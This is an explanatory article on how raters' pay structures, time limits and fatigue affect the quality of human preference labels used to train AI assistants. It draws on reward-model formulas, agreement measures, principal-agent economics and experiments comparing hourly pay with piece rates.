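# How pay, time pressure and fatigue affect the quality of human preference labels

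## How preference labels are collected, paid for and checked

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt a person judged best. Companies that build AI assistants buy these labels in large numbers and use them to train the assistants to write the kind of response people chose. The raters who make these choices are paid, often work under time limits, and sometimes work for hours at a stretch. Each of these conditions can affect how closely a rater reads, and the label alone doesn't show whether the rater read the responses closely or only glanced at them.

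Much of the controlled research on pay, time pressure and fatigue covers other kinds of labelling, such as sorting images or rating search results. Comparing two long responses takes more reading and usually has no answer key, so those findings apply only partly to preference labels.

### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Four raters judged each pair of responses in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. They picked a winner or declared a tie, and marked whether their preference was slight or significant. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives one pair as an example of raters disagreeing over length. The prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste.

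*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is the best public account of preference labelling work. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions labelled about 40,000 comparisons. The preceding conversation averaged about 2,600 characters and each of the two responses about 1,700, so a comparison took roughly a thousand words of reading. Raters answered on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They were also instructed to score each response on five qualities and to explain each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. A hurried rater could skip much of this work.

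Three to five raters judged each comparison. NVIDIA dropped a comparison if any rater called both responses invalid. For each remaining comparison, it kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the comparison; otherwise, it used their rounded average. If that average was zero, NVIDIA kept the comparison in the published data but did not use it for training.

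What remains is a long list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. From it the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

P(a rater prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

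Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap between them matters. Training compares this prediction with the actual label and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the rater spent reading. If the rater chose A, it is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, in the opposite direction. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where the predictions match the observed frequencies, so if four raters in five prefer A, the gap settles near 1.39, which predicts 80%.

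The reward model then scores the assistant's responses to new prompts in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference data.

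### Developers, vendors and raters

Developers often get preference labels through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the raters. NVIDIA got its English and coding labels through Scale AI and its multilingual labels through a second vendor, Translated. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has bought such data, says in a lecture that a typical contract costs around $500,000 and runs in several batches (Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*). He says much of the data in the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. The two sides also agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders seldom see.

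The developer therefore decides what counts as a good label, but the vendor may set the rater's pay. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that pay at Scale AI depended on the project, the skills required and the regional cost of living. Such disclosures are rare. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's reports on its Gemini models and found no account of how Google trained or screened its raters, how many labels it collected or whether it filtered them.

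Toni Allen rated Google Search results from home in Oklahoma as a subcontractor, but logged into Google's own portal for each task (Allen 2024). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. In that survey, 66% of respondents said they spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Their median wage was $15 an hour. The respondents did many kinds of data work, and people who answer a union's survey may not be typical of data workers.

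Advertised rates for specialist work are much higher. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Platforms advertised $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. These rates cover all kinds of AI training work, and what a rater takes home can differ a good deal from the advertised rate, partly because of how the pay is structured.

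### Forms of pay and control of time

Raters paid by the hour earn the same however many labels they produce in that hour. Google's search and advertising raters at the vendor Appen were paid this way. KQED reported that they earned $14 to $14.50 an hour and could work at most 29 hours a week.

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each completed task, however long it takes. Job adverts can blur the difference between piece rates and hourly pay. A 2025 listing for a search rater, UNC Charlotte's *Spanish Rater*, gives "estimated hourly earnings" of $14 but says payment depends on completed tasks. Suppose a vendor pays $3 per comparison and expects each to take 12 minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A rater who checks the facts and needs 20 minutes earns $9 an hour, while one who decides in four minutes earns $45. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement between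 labellers, James (2026) argues that flat payments in general leave slow, careful workers with very low wages and reward speed over accuracy.

With either form of pay, a vendor can also offer an accuracy bonus based on some measure of label quality, though the bonus can be only as good as that measure.

Vendors also control time directly. A timer sets a strict limit on a single task, while a quota requires a number of tasks per hour, shift or week. A quota of five comparisons an hour allows an average of 12 minutes each, and raters can use time saved on easy comparisons for hard ones, which a timer does not allow. The average estimated time (AET) is the time a vendor or its client assigns to a task, and it can be used as a limit, a basis for pay or a measure of performance. If the vendor pays an hourly wage but counts only the AET, the wage is effectively a piece rate, because a rater who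 takes 20 minutes over a 12-minute task is paid for only 12. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with AETs felt that the AETs were often too short for accurate work.

### Three measures of label quality

A vendor can check whether raters are careful by comparing their labels with known answers, other raters' labels, or their own earlier labels.

To check raters, vendors mix golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer, in with the ordinary ones. This works when one response contains a plain mistake, but not when the comparison has no right answer. If a vendor uses only clear-cut cases, raters who only skim may pass too.

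When a comparison has no known correct answer, an expert's label can be used instead, but the expert may simply have different tastes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels an ideal checker would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fraction of the comparisons. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the checker would need 100 to 500 labels per rater, because most of the comparisons were close calls, on which careful and careless labels look much alike. A weekly review of a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would therefore take a few hundred expert checks. They remark that a company paying for that many checks could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

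Agreement between raters is cheaper to obtain. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, pairs of human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. Some of that would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree 80% of the time and each picks the first response half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If both pick the first response 90% of the time, chance would produce 82% agreement, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11.

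Kappa corrects for luck and for lopsided answers, but not for a shortcut that raters share. If two raters read nothing and always choose the longer response, and the longer response comes first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, observed agreement is 100%, and kappa is 1. James warns that time pressure from deadlines encourages superficial judgments and may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons".

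Published kappas also depend on how the data was filtered before agreement was calculated. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for the NVIDIA labels, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On the same measure, Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.268 for MultiPref with no answers removed. NVIDIA's stricter recruitment probably explains part of the gap. But NVIDIA had also kept only the three answers that agreed most for each comparison and discarded the comparisons with the widest splits, which raises kappa regardless of how carefully the raters worked. The 0.89 is therefore poor evidence about the raters who produced the full set of labels.

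The third measure, self-consistency, is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same comparison again. Liu and colleagues favour it for preference labels because it compares raters only with themselves, so differences in taste don't affect the score and nobody has to pay an expert. Their simple model assumes that a rater judges some share of the comparisons with care, called the commitment level, and labels the rest at random. Random labelling lowers self-consistency, but the model doesn't cover raters who follow a rule such as "take the longer one" or who remember their first answer and repeat it. Both kinds of rater score perfectly, while a careful rater may change their label on a near tie.

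### Why disagreement does not prove carelessness

Raters may disagree even when they have all read both responses to the end, because some people want a detailed answer and others want a short one. Zhang and colleagues found that raters split over the better response in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, excluding cases where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters held strong opposing preferences less often, in 11% and 15% of comparisons. The researchers then sorted samples of all the splits by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length contributed to 38% of the splits sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, ambiguous prompts to about a fifth in each dataset, and factual errors or garbled output to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not mistakes by raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025),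 a paper on a family of reward models, likewise found that some preferences remained ill-defined even under a structured labelling protocol.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the method supports, because the researchers assigned causes by looking at the finished comparisons, without watching anyone work. A rater who prefers thorough answers and a rater who picks the longer answer because time is short would leave the same label, and both cases would count as a difference over length. A disagreement that looks like a difference in taste could therefore still come from carelessness, although disagreement alone doesn't prove it.

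### Random error, shared bias and change over time

The damage done by careless labels depends on the pattern of the errors. When errors are random, the rater is guessing and is as likely to favour one response as the other. Adding raters and taking the majority label is a good remedy for this kind of error. If each of three raters independently mislabels a clear-cut comparison 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and with five raters about 6%.

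Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction, such as favoring length or a confident tone when pressed for time. A majority vote doesn't remove this error, so the reward model learns it as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found signs of such a pattern in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If errors had been scattered evenly around each rater's real opinion, the averages would have stayed roughly the same. The raters were judging harm, though, so the finding may not apply to choices between two long responses.

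A bias may also be specific to one vendor's workforce. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm preferences, while Translated's clustered around "slightly better". They suspect the vendors train their raters differently, but Translated's multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

The third kind of fault is change over time. A rater may read closely in the first hour and skim in the fourth, or apply a stricter standard in March than in January. Lambert lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind reward models. This drift doesn't show up in an average. A rater who gets 95% of golden questions right in the morning and 75% in the afternoon has the same average as one who gets 85% all day, provided the questions are spread evenly. If the long coding comparisons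 always come last, most of the judgments raters make while tired will be about code. Repeating a comparison ten minutes later does little to reveal this, because the rater is tired both times.

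## Why the pay contract changes how carefully a rater works

Careful reading takes time, but a preference label doesn't show how long the rater spent. If the pay is the same either way, the rater loses by reading more. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party chooses how much effort to make and another, who can't observe that choice, bears much of the loss when the effort is low. The term doesn't imply bad character. Liu and colleagues assume that raters mean no harm and list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor labels.

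The standard tool for studying moral hazard is the principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the company) offers a contract and an agent (the rater) then decides how hard to work. Holmström's Nobel lecture on this work, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient. In each case the principal can tie pay to results, but results also depend on luck. A rater who reads everything may still disagree with the company's expert on a close call and lose a bonus.

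### Putting a number on care

The commitment level in the model of Liu and colleagues, written η (the Greek letter eta), turns the rater's hidden choice into a number. If careful raters would choose response A with probability *p*, and the labels given without care are coin flips, then

P(the rater picks A) = η × *p* + (1 − η) × 0.5

With *p* at 80% and η at 0.5, the rater picks A 65% of the time.

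Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a variant based on the Bradley-Terry formula. It multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores, *a* − *b*, by a commitment level θ between 0 and 1:

P(the rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (*a* − *b*)))

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and at θ = 0 the choice is a coin flip. In between, the curve is flatter, so the rater needs a larger difference in quality to pick the better response as often as at θ = 1. The coin-flip version suits a rater who reads some comparisons properly and clicks through the rest, while the flattened curve is closer to a rater who skims them all.

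| Careful raters who prefer A | Coin-flip model, η = 0.5 | Flattened curve, θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% |
| 98% | 74% | 88% |

The two kinds of half-committed rater look the same on close calls. On an obvious comparison, the coin-flipper picks the worse response about a quarter of the time and the skimmer only about one time in eight, so skimmers pass clear-cut golden questions more easily.

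In both versions, a rater is equally committed on every comparison. That assumption is probably wrong for long responses, where care takes the most time and raters are most tempted to skip it.

### What the rater and the company each want

Liu and colleagues write the rater's utility, meaning how well off the contract leaves the rater, as

U(rater) = G(*w*) − E(η)

Here *w* is the payment for a fixed batch of labels, G is what the money is worth to the rater, and E is the cost of the effort. G rises more slowly as *w* grows, which makes the rater averse to risk: an uncertain payment is worth less than a certain one with the same average. E rises faster as η grows, so the last few points of care are the most expensive. The company's utility is

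U(company) = μ(η) − *w*

where μ is the value of the labels, which rises with care but with diminishing returns. The rater accepts the contract only if it promises at least as much utility as turning it down.

Suppose a batch is worth $160 × η to the company, care costs the rater the equivalent of $100 × η², and the rater could clear $50 doing something else. This example ignores the rater's dislike of risk. If the company could see η, it would ask for 0.8, because beyond that point extra care costs the rater more than it is worth to the company. It would pay $114, of which $64 covers the effort and $50 matches the alternative. If the company can't see η and still pays a flat $114, the rater clears $50 by working at 0.8 but $114 by guessing throughout.

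So even a company with perfect information would not pay for perfect care. In this model, raters who get a flat payment with no checks take no care at all. Tying pay to checks on the labels recovers part of the loss, and checking more labels recovers more of it.

### Paying for what can be counted

The prediction that raters on flat pay will take no care assumes that they dislike even a little effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assumed instead that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and need extra pay only to go beyond it. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output. One of their examples is teacher bonuses based on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test didn't cover.

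Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a worker who divides attention between an activity the employer can measure and one the employer can't. If only the measured activity is rewarded, each minute spent on the other means giving up some of the reward. When both draw on the same stock of attention, the worker puts all of it into the rewarded activity, even if the reward is small. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no financial reason to favour either activity and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the best of the linear contracts they studied is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

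Preference labelling fits this description well. The company can count labels but not careful reading, and rereading a response leaves less time for the next comparison. Holmström concludes that an employer can get quality in two ways. It can pay for measured quality, even if the measure is poor, or it can weaken the reward for quantity, so that workers give up less pay by being careful. The second way works only if raters supply some care without being paid extra for it. The two models disagree about whether raters do this, and theory can't settle the question.

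In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) tested the multitask argument directly on 126 factory workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They offered an output bonus worth roughly 40% of base salary and hired inspectors to check every unit secretly. Hourly output rose by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3%. Nearly all of this came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 50.1% and their defect rate by 97.2%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 4.9% more, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working close to their limit. The version published in 2018 also reports a significant loss of quality only among the flat-wage workers.

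By contrast, piece-rate pay reduced errors in an experiment with envelope packers. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired temporary workers for a two-day charity mailing. Some earned $9 an hour, while others earned $8 plus 20 cents per envelope. The two groups packed at about the same speed, 14 and 13 envelopes an hour. The clearest difference in errors was in the paperwork that went with each letter, where the hourly group made 0.49 errors per envelope and the piece-rate group 0.20. The researchers' explanation is that workers didn't know how closely they were being checked, and took the piece rate as a sign that an employer who counted each person's envelopes would probably inspect them too. A laboratory experiment supported this account.

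The envelope and factory results conflict less than they first appear to. A packer who managed two more envelopes an hour gained only 40 cents, so packers had little reason to rush. The uncertainty about checking would also fade in a longer job, because a rater who has spent months on the same platform has had time to learn how often a careless label has consequences. Neither experiment gives the size of the effect on preference labels, because mistakes in packing and assembly leave visible defects, and a careless choice between two reasonable responses often doesn't.

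### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance that a rater's label matches a trusted reference judgment depends on the minutes spent, *t*:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.35 × (1 − e^(−*t*/3))

A rater who answers immediately is right half the time by chance. Accuracy rises quickly with more time, then levels off towards 85% rather than 100% because careful people sometimes disagree. The expression in brackets serves as η and equals 0.49 after two minutes and 0.86 after six.

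Now suppose the company pays a piece rate of $2 per comparison. A rater who spends two minutes on each comparison is about 67% accurate and earns $60 an hour. One who spends six minutes is about 80% accurate and earns $20. The slower rater could have used the extra four minutes to label two more comparisons at the faster pace, so the 13-point gain in accuracy costs that rater $4 per comparison. The company pays $2 for the label in both cases, so the rater bears the whole cost of the better label. A rater who spends only 30 seconds on each comparison earns even more, $240 an hour, but is 55% accurate, which is barely better than guessing.

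If the company pays $20 an hour instead, a six-minute label costs it $2 and a two-minute label costs it 67 cents. The rater no longer earns more by rushing, but the company may now want to hurry the rater. How long the rater spends on each comparison then depends on quotas, supervision and conscience. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, notes that employers who pay by the hour usually also set a minimum output and dismiss people who keep falling short of it. In Lazear's model, every hourly worker produces exactly that minimum. A quota of ten comparisons an hour would allow six minutes for each, while a quota of 30 would allow only two, and the rater would earn a third of what a piece-rate rater earns at that speed.

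### Why paying for correct labels still rewards haste

The obvious fix is to pay only for correct labels. The table compares the plain piece rate with two such schemes, on the generous assumption that the company can tell which labels are correct. One scheme pays $2 for each correct label and nothing for a wrong one. The other pays $4 for a correct label and deducts $4 for a wrong one, so pure guessing earns nothing on average.

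| Minutes per comparison | Accuracy | $2 per label | $2 per correct label | $4 gained or lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | $120 an hour | $72 an hour | $48 an hour |
| 2 | 67% | $60 | $40 | $41 |
| 4 | 76% | $30 | $23 | $31 |
| 6 | 80% | $20 | $16 | $24 |

Under all three schemes, the faster rater earns more. Suppose a rater who earns $2 per correct label has spent two minutes on a comparison. A third minute would raise accuracy by five percentage points, worth 10 cents. Spending that minute on new comparisons at the same pace would produce half a label with a 67% chance of being right, worth 67 cents. Moving on pays more whenever extra time on a comparison adds less and less accuracy from the first second. Deducting money for errors removes the income from pure guessing and greatly reduces the pay lost by working carefully, but the faster rater still earns more.

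Pay per correct label also gives raters who work with an AI assistant less reason to check its answers as it improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who receives an AI's suggested answer and decides how hard to check it. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the worker catches a share *q* of its errors, the final accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), so checking can add at most *p*. At $2 per correct answer, perfect checking earns the worker an average of 20 cents more per task when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 2 cents more when it errs 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues proved that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Their model assumes that every task has a true answer and that the employer supplies the AI, but a rater who secretly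 asked a chatbot which response was better would face much the same incentive.

### Minimum reading times and quality thresholds

When the responses are long, accuracy probably doesn't start rising right away, because a rater who has read the prompt and half of one response knows little about which of the two is better. Suppose the first two minutes of reading add nothing to accuracy and the same curve begins after that. At $2 per correct label, instant guessing still pays best, because each guess earns $1 on average. If a rater instead gains $4 for a correct label and loses $4 for a wrong one, guessing earns nothing on average, and the best choice is now about five minutes per comparison, which gives 72% accuracy and $21 an hour. A rater who stops after three minutes earns only $16 an hour, because two of those minutes added nothing to accuracy. So a contract that makes guesses worthless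 can reward moderate care if raters have to read for a while before their accuracy improves.

A company can also impose a minimum time per comparison by disabling the submit button. With a six-minute lock and a $2 piece rate, a rater who does one comparison at a time can earn at most $20 an hour and gains nothing by finishing early. But the rater can still do something else instead of reading while the button is locked.

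With a quality threshold, the company pays the $2 piece rate only to raters whose accuracy reaches a set level. On the original curve, a rater needs about three minutes and 45 seconds per comparison to reach a 75% threshold, and earns $32 an hour. Raising the threshold to 80% increases the time to just under six minutes and reduces earnings to about $21 an hour. Either way, the rater has no financial reason to exceed the threshold. These figures assume that the company measures accuracy perfectly. If it checks only a handful of labels, some hasty raters will pass by luck and some careful ones will fail.

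Safelite, a US company that replaces car windshields, enforced a threshold of this kind with some success. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear found that the same worker installed about 20% more windows after the change. If a windshield broke because of poor fitting, the installer had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass, so a rushed job could cost more than it earned. The arrangement depended on bad work usually showing up quickly and on the company knowing who had done it. Neither condition holds for preference labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, developers pool one rater's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data, so they can learn almost nothing about any single rater from the finished assistant's performance.

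### What the example leaves out

The rater in the worked example cares only about money per hour. Many people also want to do a job properly, and Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for this in their model by assuming that workers enjoy work up to a point. This pride would make hourly pay look better than it does in Liu and colleagues' model. It would also slow down a piece-rate rater, although it would have to be strong to outweigh the difference between $60 and $20 an hour.

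Fear of dismissal can make raters careful even without a quality threshold. A rater who expects months of steady work has much more to lose from one bad review than someone whose project may end next week. The threat also depends on the company noticing careless work, so poor measurement weakens it just as it weakens a bonus.

The example gives every rater the same accuracy curve, but an experienced programmer may judge a coding comparison better in three minutes than a novice can in 20. When raters differ in skill, the pay contract affects who stays in the job as well as how they work. At Safelite, total output per worker rose by 36%. Individual installers produced 20% more, and Lazear attributes most of the remaining increase to the company keeping and hiring more productive installers. If a labelling vendor counts only speed, the same sorting could favour people who are comfortable skimming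 rather than people who are good at judging.

The curve also stays fixed all day, but a rater probably needs more minutes to reach the same accuracy as they tire over the shift. Piece rates may make raters tire sooner. Lazear cites a study of tree planters in British Columbia who planted more under piece rates but tired more quickly.

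## Hourly pay, pay per task and the level of pay

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to hourly pay or pay per task and then compared their preference labels. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who searched graphs for signs of planets, transcribed handwriting or sorted photographs, mostly for a few minutes at a time.

### Pay by the minute, by the task or by the mark

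*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment closest to preference labelling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked for planets around distant stars. Each task was a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days, and workers drew a box around any small dip they thought was caused by a planet passing in front of the star. The work resembles comparing two long responses in that there is a lot of material to go through, the important detail is easy to miss, and extra effort generally improves the result. But this task has right answers, because the graphs used for scoring contained simulated planets.

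The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to earn 8 cents per minute, 3.31 cents per graph or 1.97 cents per box. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy. In a pilot, the researchers had based the rates on how unpaid volunteers behaved and expected everyone to earn about $4.80 an hour. Workers on the box rate drew so many boxes that they averaged $11 an hour, and those on the graph rate averaged $8. The researchers then cut both rates to bring earnings closer together.

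| Pay scheme | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that marked a planet | Planet dips found | Hourly earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cents per minute | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% | $4.80 |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% | $5.58 |
| 1.97 cents per box | 28.0 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% | $4.80 |

Workers on the minute rate spent 62% longer on each graph than those on the piece rate. They were idle for more of that time (15% against 10%), but even without the idle time they spent about 50% longer. They were also more accurate, although accuracy differed much less than speed. The piece rate did the most harm on the hardest graphs, where workers on it found by far the fewest planets. If the same holds for preference labels, the piece rate would do the most harm on the comparisons that need the most reading.

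The better work, done at 8 cents a minute, cost about 4.6 cents a graph, 40% more than under the piece rate. A buyer could instead spend the difference on extra labels at the piece rate. That would help if hurried workers make different mistakes, but not if they all miss the same faint dips.

Workers paid by the minute took the most care in Mao and colleagues' experiment, although the pay model of Liu and colleagues predicts that workers on a flat wage with no checks take none. The result fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do a certain amount of work willingly. Fear may also have made the workers careful. Many told Mao and colleagues that they had stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some worried that a rejection would damage their record on the platform. The software also ended the session of anyone who did nothing for three minutes.

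### Who accepts hourly pay

Workers in the planet experiment were assigned to pay schemes at random. In a real labour market, people choose their jobs partly by how they pay, and those who prefer hourly pay may differ from those who prefer a piece rate. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the effect of the contract on effort from its effect on who accepts it.

About 3,000 workers on Prolific, another online platform, took a five-minute job typing out handwritten sentences. Everyone received $1, and a control group also received 3 cents per correct sentence. The others could choose between this piece rate and a fixed sum, which Herbst varied at random from 10 cents to $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. Of the workers offered $3 an hour or less, 21% chose the fixed sum, compared with 74% of those offered more than $10.

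If the workers who chose the fixed wage typed less than those who chose the piece rate, the fixed wage might have made them slow, or slow typists might have preferred it. Because the offers were assigned at random, the groups should have been equally good typists on average. So if a group that received a more generous offer types less overall, counting those who declined, the likely cause is that more of its members are working for a fixed wage.

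Herbst valued output at 3 cents per sentence. The control group produced $8.12 of output an hour, and the groups offered a fixed wage of $10.80 or more produced $7.77, a difference of 35 cents. Only about 74% of the people in those groups took the fixed wage, so it reduced output by an average of about 47 cents an hour among those who did. Herbst's main estimate, which uses all the offers, is a reduction of 51 cents, or 6.4% of average output. An earlier version, *Asymmetric Information in Labor Contracts* (Herbst, 2024), reported a 6.3% reduction.

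To find out who accepts a fixed wage, Herbst compared workers who had the same contract and pay but had been willing to accept different offers. In the experiment's second stage, after workers had chosen but before they started typing, Herbst raised the wage to $21 an hour for a random subset of those who had accepted less. Among these workers, those who had accepted $3 or less produced work worth $5.65 an hour, those who had accepted $3.60 to $9.60 produced $6.93, and those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $7.47. Low fixed wages therefore attracted slower typists, while faster ones preferred the piece rate. The pattern remained after Herbst adjusted for demographics and work experience, so a vendor could not easily use those traits to screen for speed. The surprise raise had no measurable effect on output.

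Herbst's output measure counts every sentence a worker completed, including those with errors. Workers completed 22 on average, about 18 of them correctly, and the piece rate paid only for the correct ones. The estimate of 6.4% would be the same whether workers on a fixed wage typed less out of idleness or because they took more trouble over each sentence. The result on selection has the same limit. A vendor that offers a low hourly wage may lose its fastest raters, but whether it loses its best ones depends on whether fast raters also judge well.

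The fixed wage reduced output far less than in the planet experiment, where workers on the minute rate completed 38% fewer graphs per minute than those on the piece rate. Much of this difference may come from the tasks. Typing a sentence has a clear end, but someone searching a graph has to decide when to stop looking. A rater comparing two long responses has to make the same decision, so the choice between paying by time and paying by task probably affects preference labelling more than it affects typing.

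### Paying more for the same task

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published the best-known experiments on the level of pay in 2009. In one, Mechanical Turk workers sorted sets of traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, into the order they were taken. This is hard when the traffic is slow. The researchers varied the pay and the difficulty, and workers could do as many sets as they liked. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

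Accounts differ on what workers were paid for. The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, reporting on a lecture by Watts, describes a bonus for accuracy, while Mao and colleagues describe a fixed payment for each completed task. If the payment was fixed, the result is not surprising, because a higher rate gives workers more reason to start another set but no more reason to get the current one right. If the payment depended on accuracy, the result is more discouraging, because workers did no better despite having a financial reason to take care.

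Mason and Watts's own explanation was anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. In a survey after the task, workers said fair pay would be more than they had received, and the better-paid workers named higher figures. Workers on the high rate therefore felt no more generously treated than those on the low rate, and were no more motivated.

Their other experiment varied how workers were paid instead of how much. Workers looked for words hidden in a jumble of letters. Some earned a piece rate for each word, while others earned money only when they had completed a whole set. Payment by the set produced better work at a lower cost. Mason and Watts called this scheme a quota, but unlike a vendor's quota, it didn't set a pace.

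For preference labels, the equivalent would be a single payment for a finished batch of comparisons. This would discourage raters from doing only the easy comparisons, but it might do little to make them more careful. Missing words show that a word puzzle is unfinished, but a rater can finish a batch of comparisons by carelessly clicking through it.

Later results on the level of pay are mixed. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* found that higher pay sometimes made labels less accurate, but the researchers had trouble finding enough participants and had to change their plans partway through the experiment. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that an incentive worth two-thirds of base pay improved performance on photographs of building entrances, and that workers spent longer on the images.

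The findings may disagree because some work is easier to check than other work. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* cites several studies in which pay had a positive effect on workers, and notes that in all of them the researchers could judge the work by objective criteria. This doesn't explain everything, since higher pay didn't help in the picture-sorting task, which was easy to check. But it is a reason to expect less from a pay rise for preference labels, where many comparisons have no right answer.

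Mechanical Turk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that higher regular pay and bonuses both made them try harder. The lowest rate they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. One respondent warned, though, that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing", because workers hurry to complete as many tasks as they can before others take them all. A vendor could create the same rush by raising its piece rate while raters compete for a limited number of tasks. A higher hourly wage would not reward rushing, although raters might stretch out the work to make it last.

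### What a flat payment does to a careful rater

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback for training AI models, also bought preference labels from people. The researchers aimed to pay an average of $15 an hour. They estimated that comparing two responses would usually take no more than a minute, so they paid 25 cents per pair, in batches of 15 pairs for $3.75. At this rate, a rater who takes two minutes per pair earns $7.50 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $45. The average could therefore be $15 an hour even if the raters who read most closely earned half that.

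Completion times vary enough that a flat rate can overpay workers on average and still underpay a sizeable minority. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) compared flat payments with actual working times in three survey studies. About 76% of workers earned more than the intended hourly wage and 24% earned less. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) cites earlier work in which flat rates overpaid workers by 168% in one case and underpaid them by 16% in another.

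Some of that minority were probably distracted or new to the task, and these figures don't prove that the slow workers were the careful ones. But a rater who checks facts and rereads both responses will usually be among the slower ones. If that rater leaves for better-paid work, the vendor loses a careful rater.

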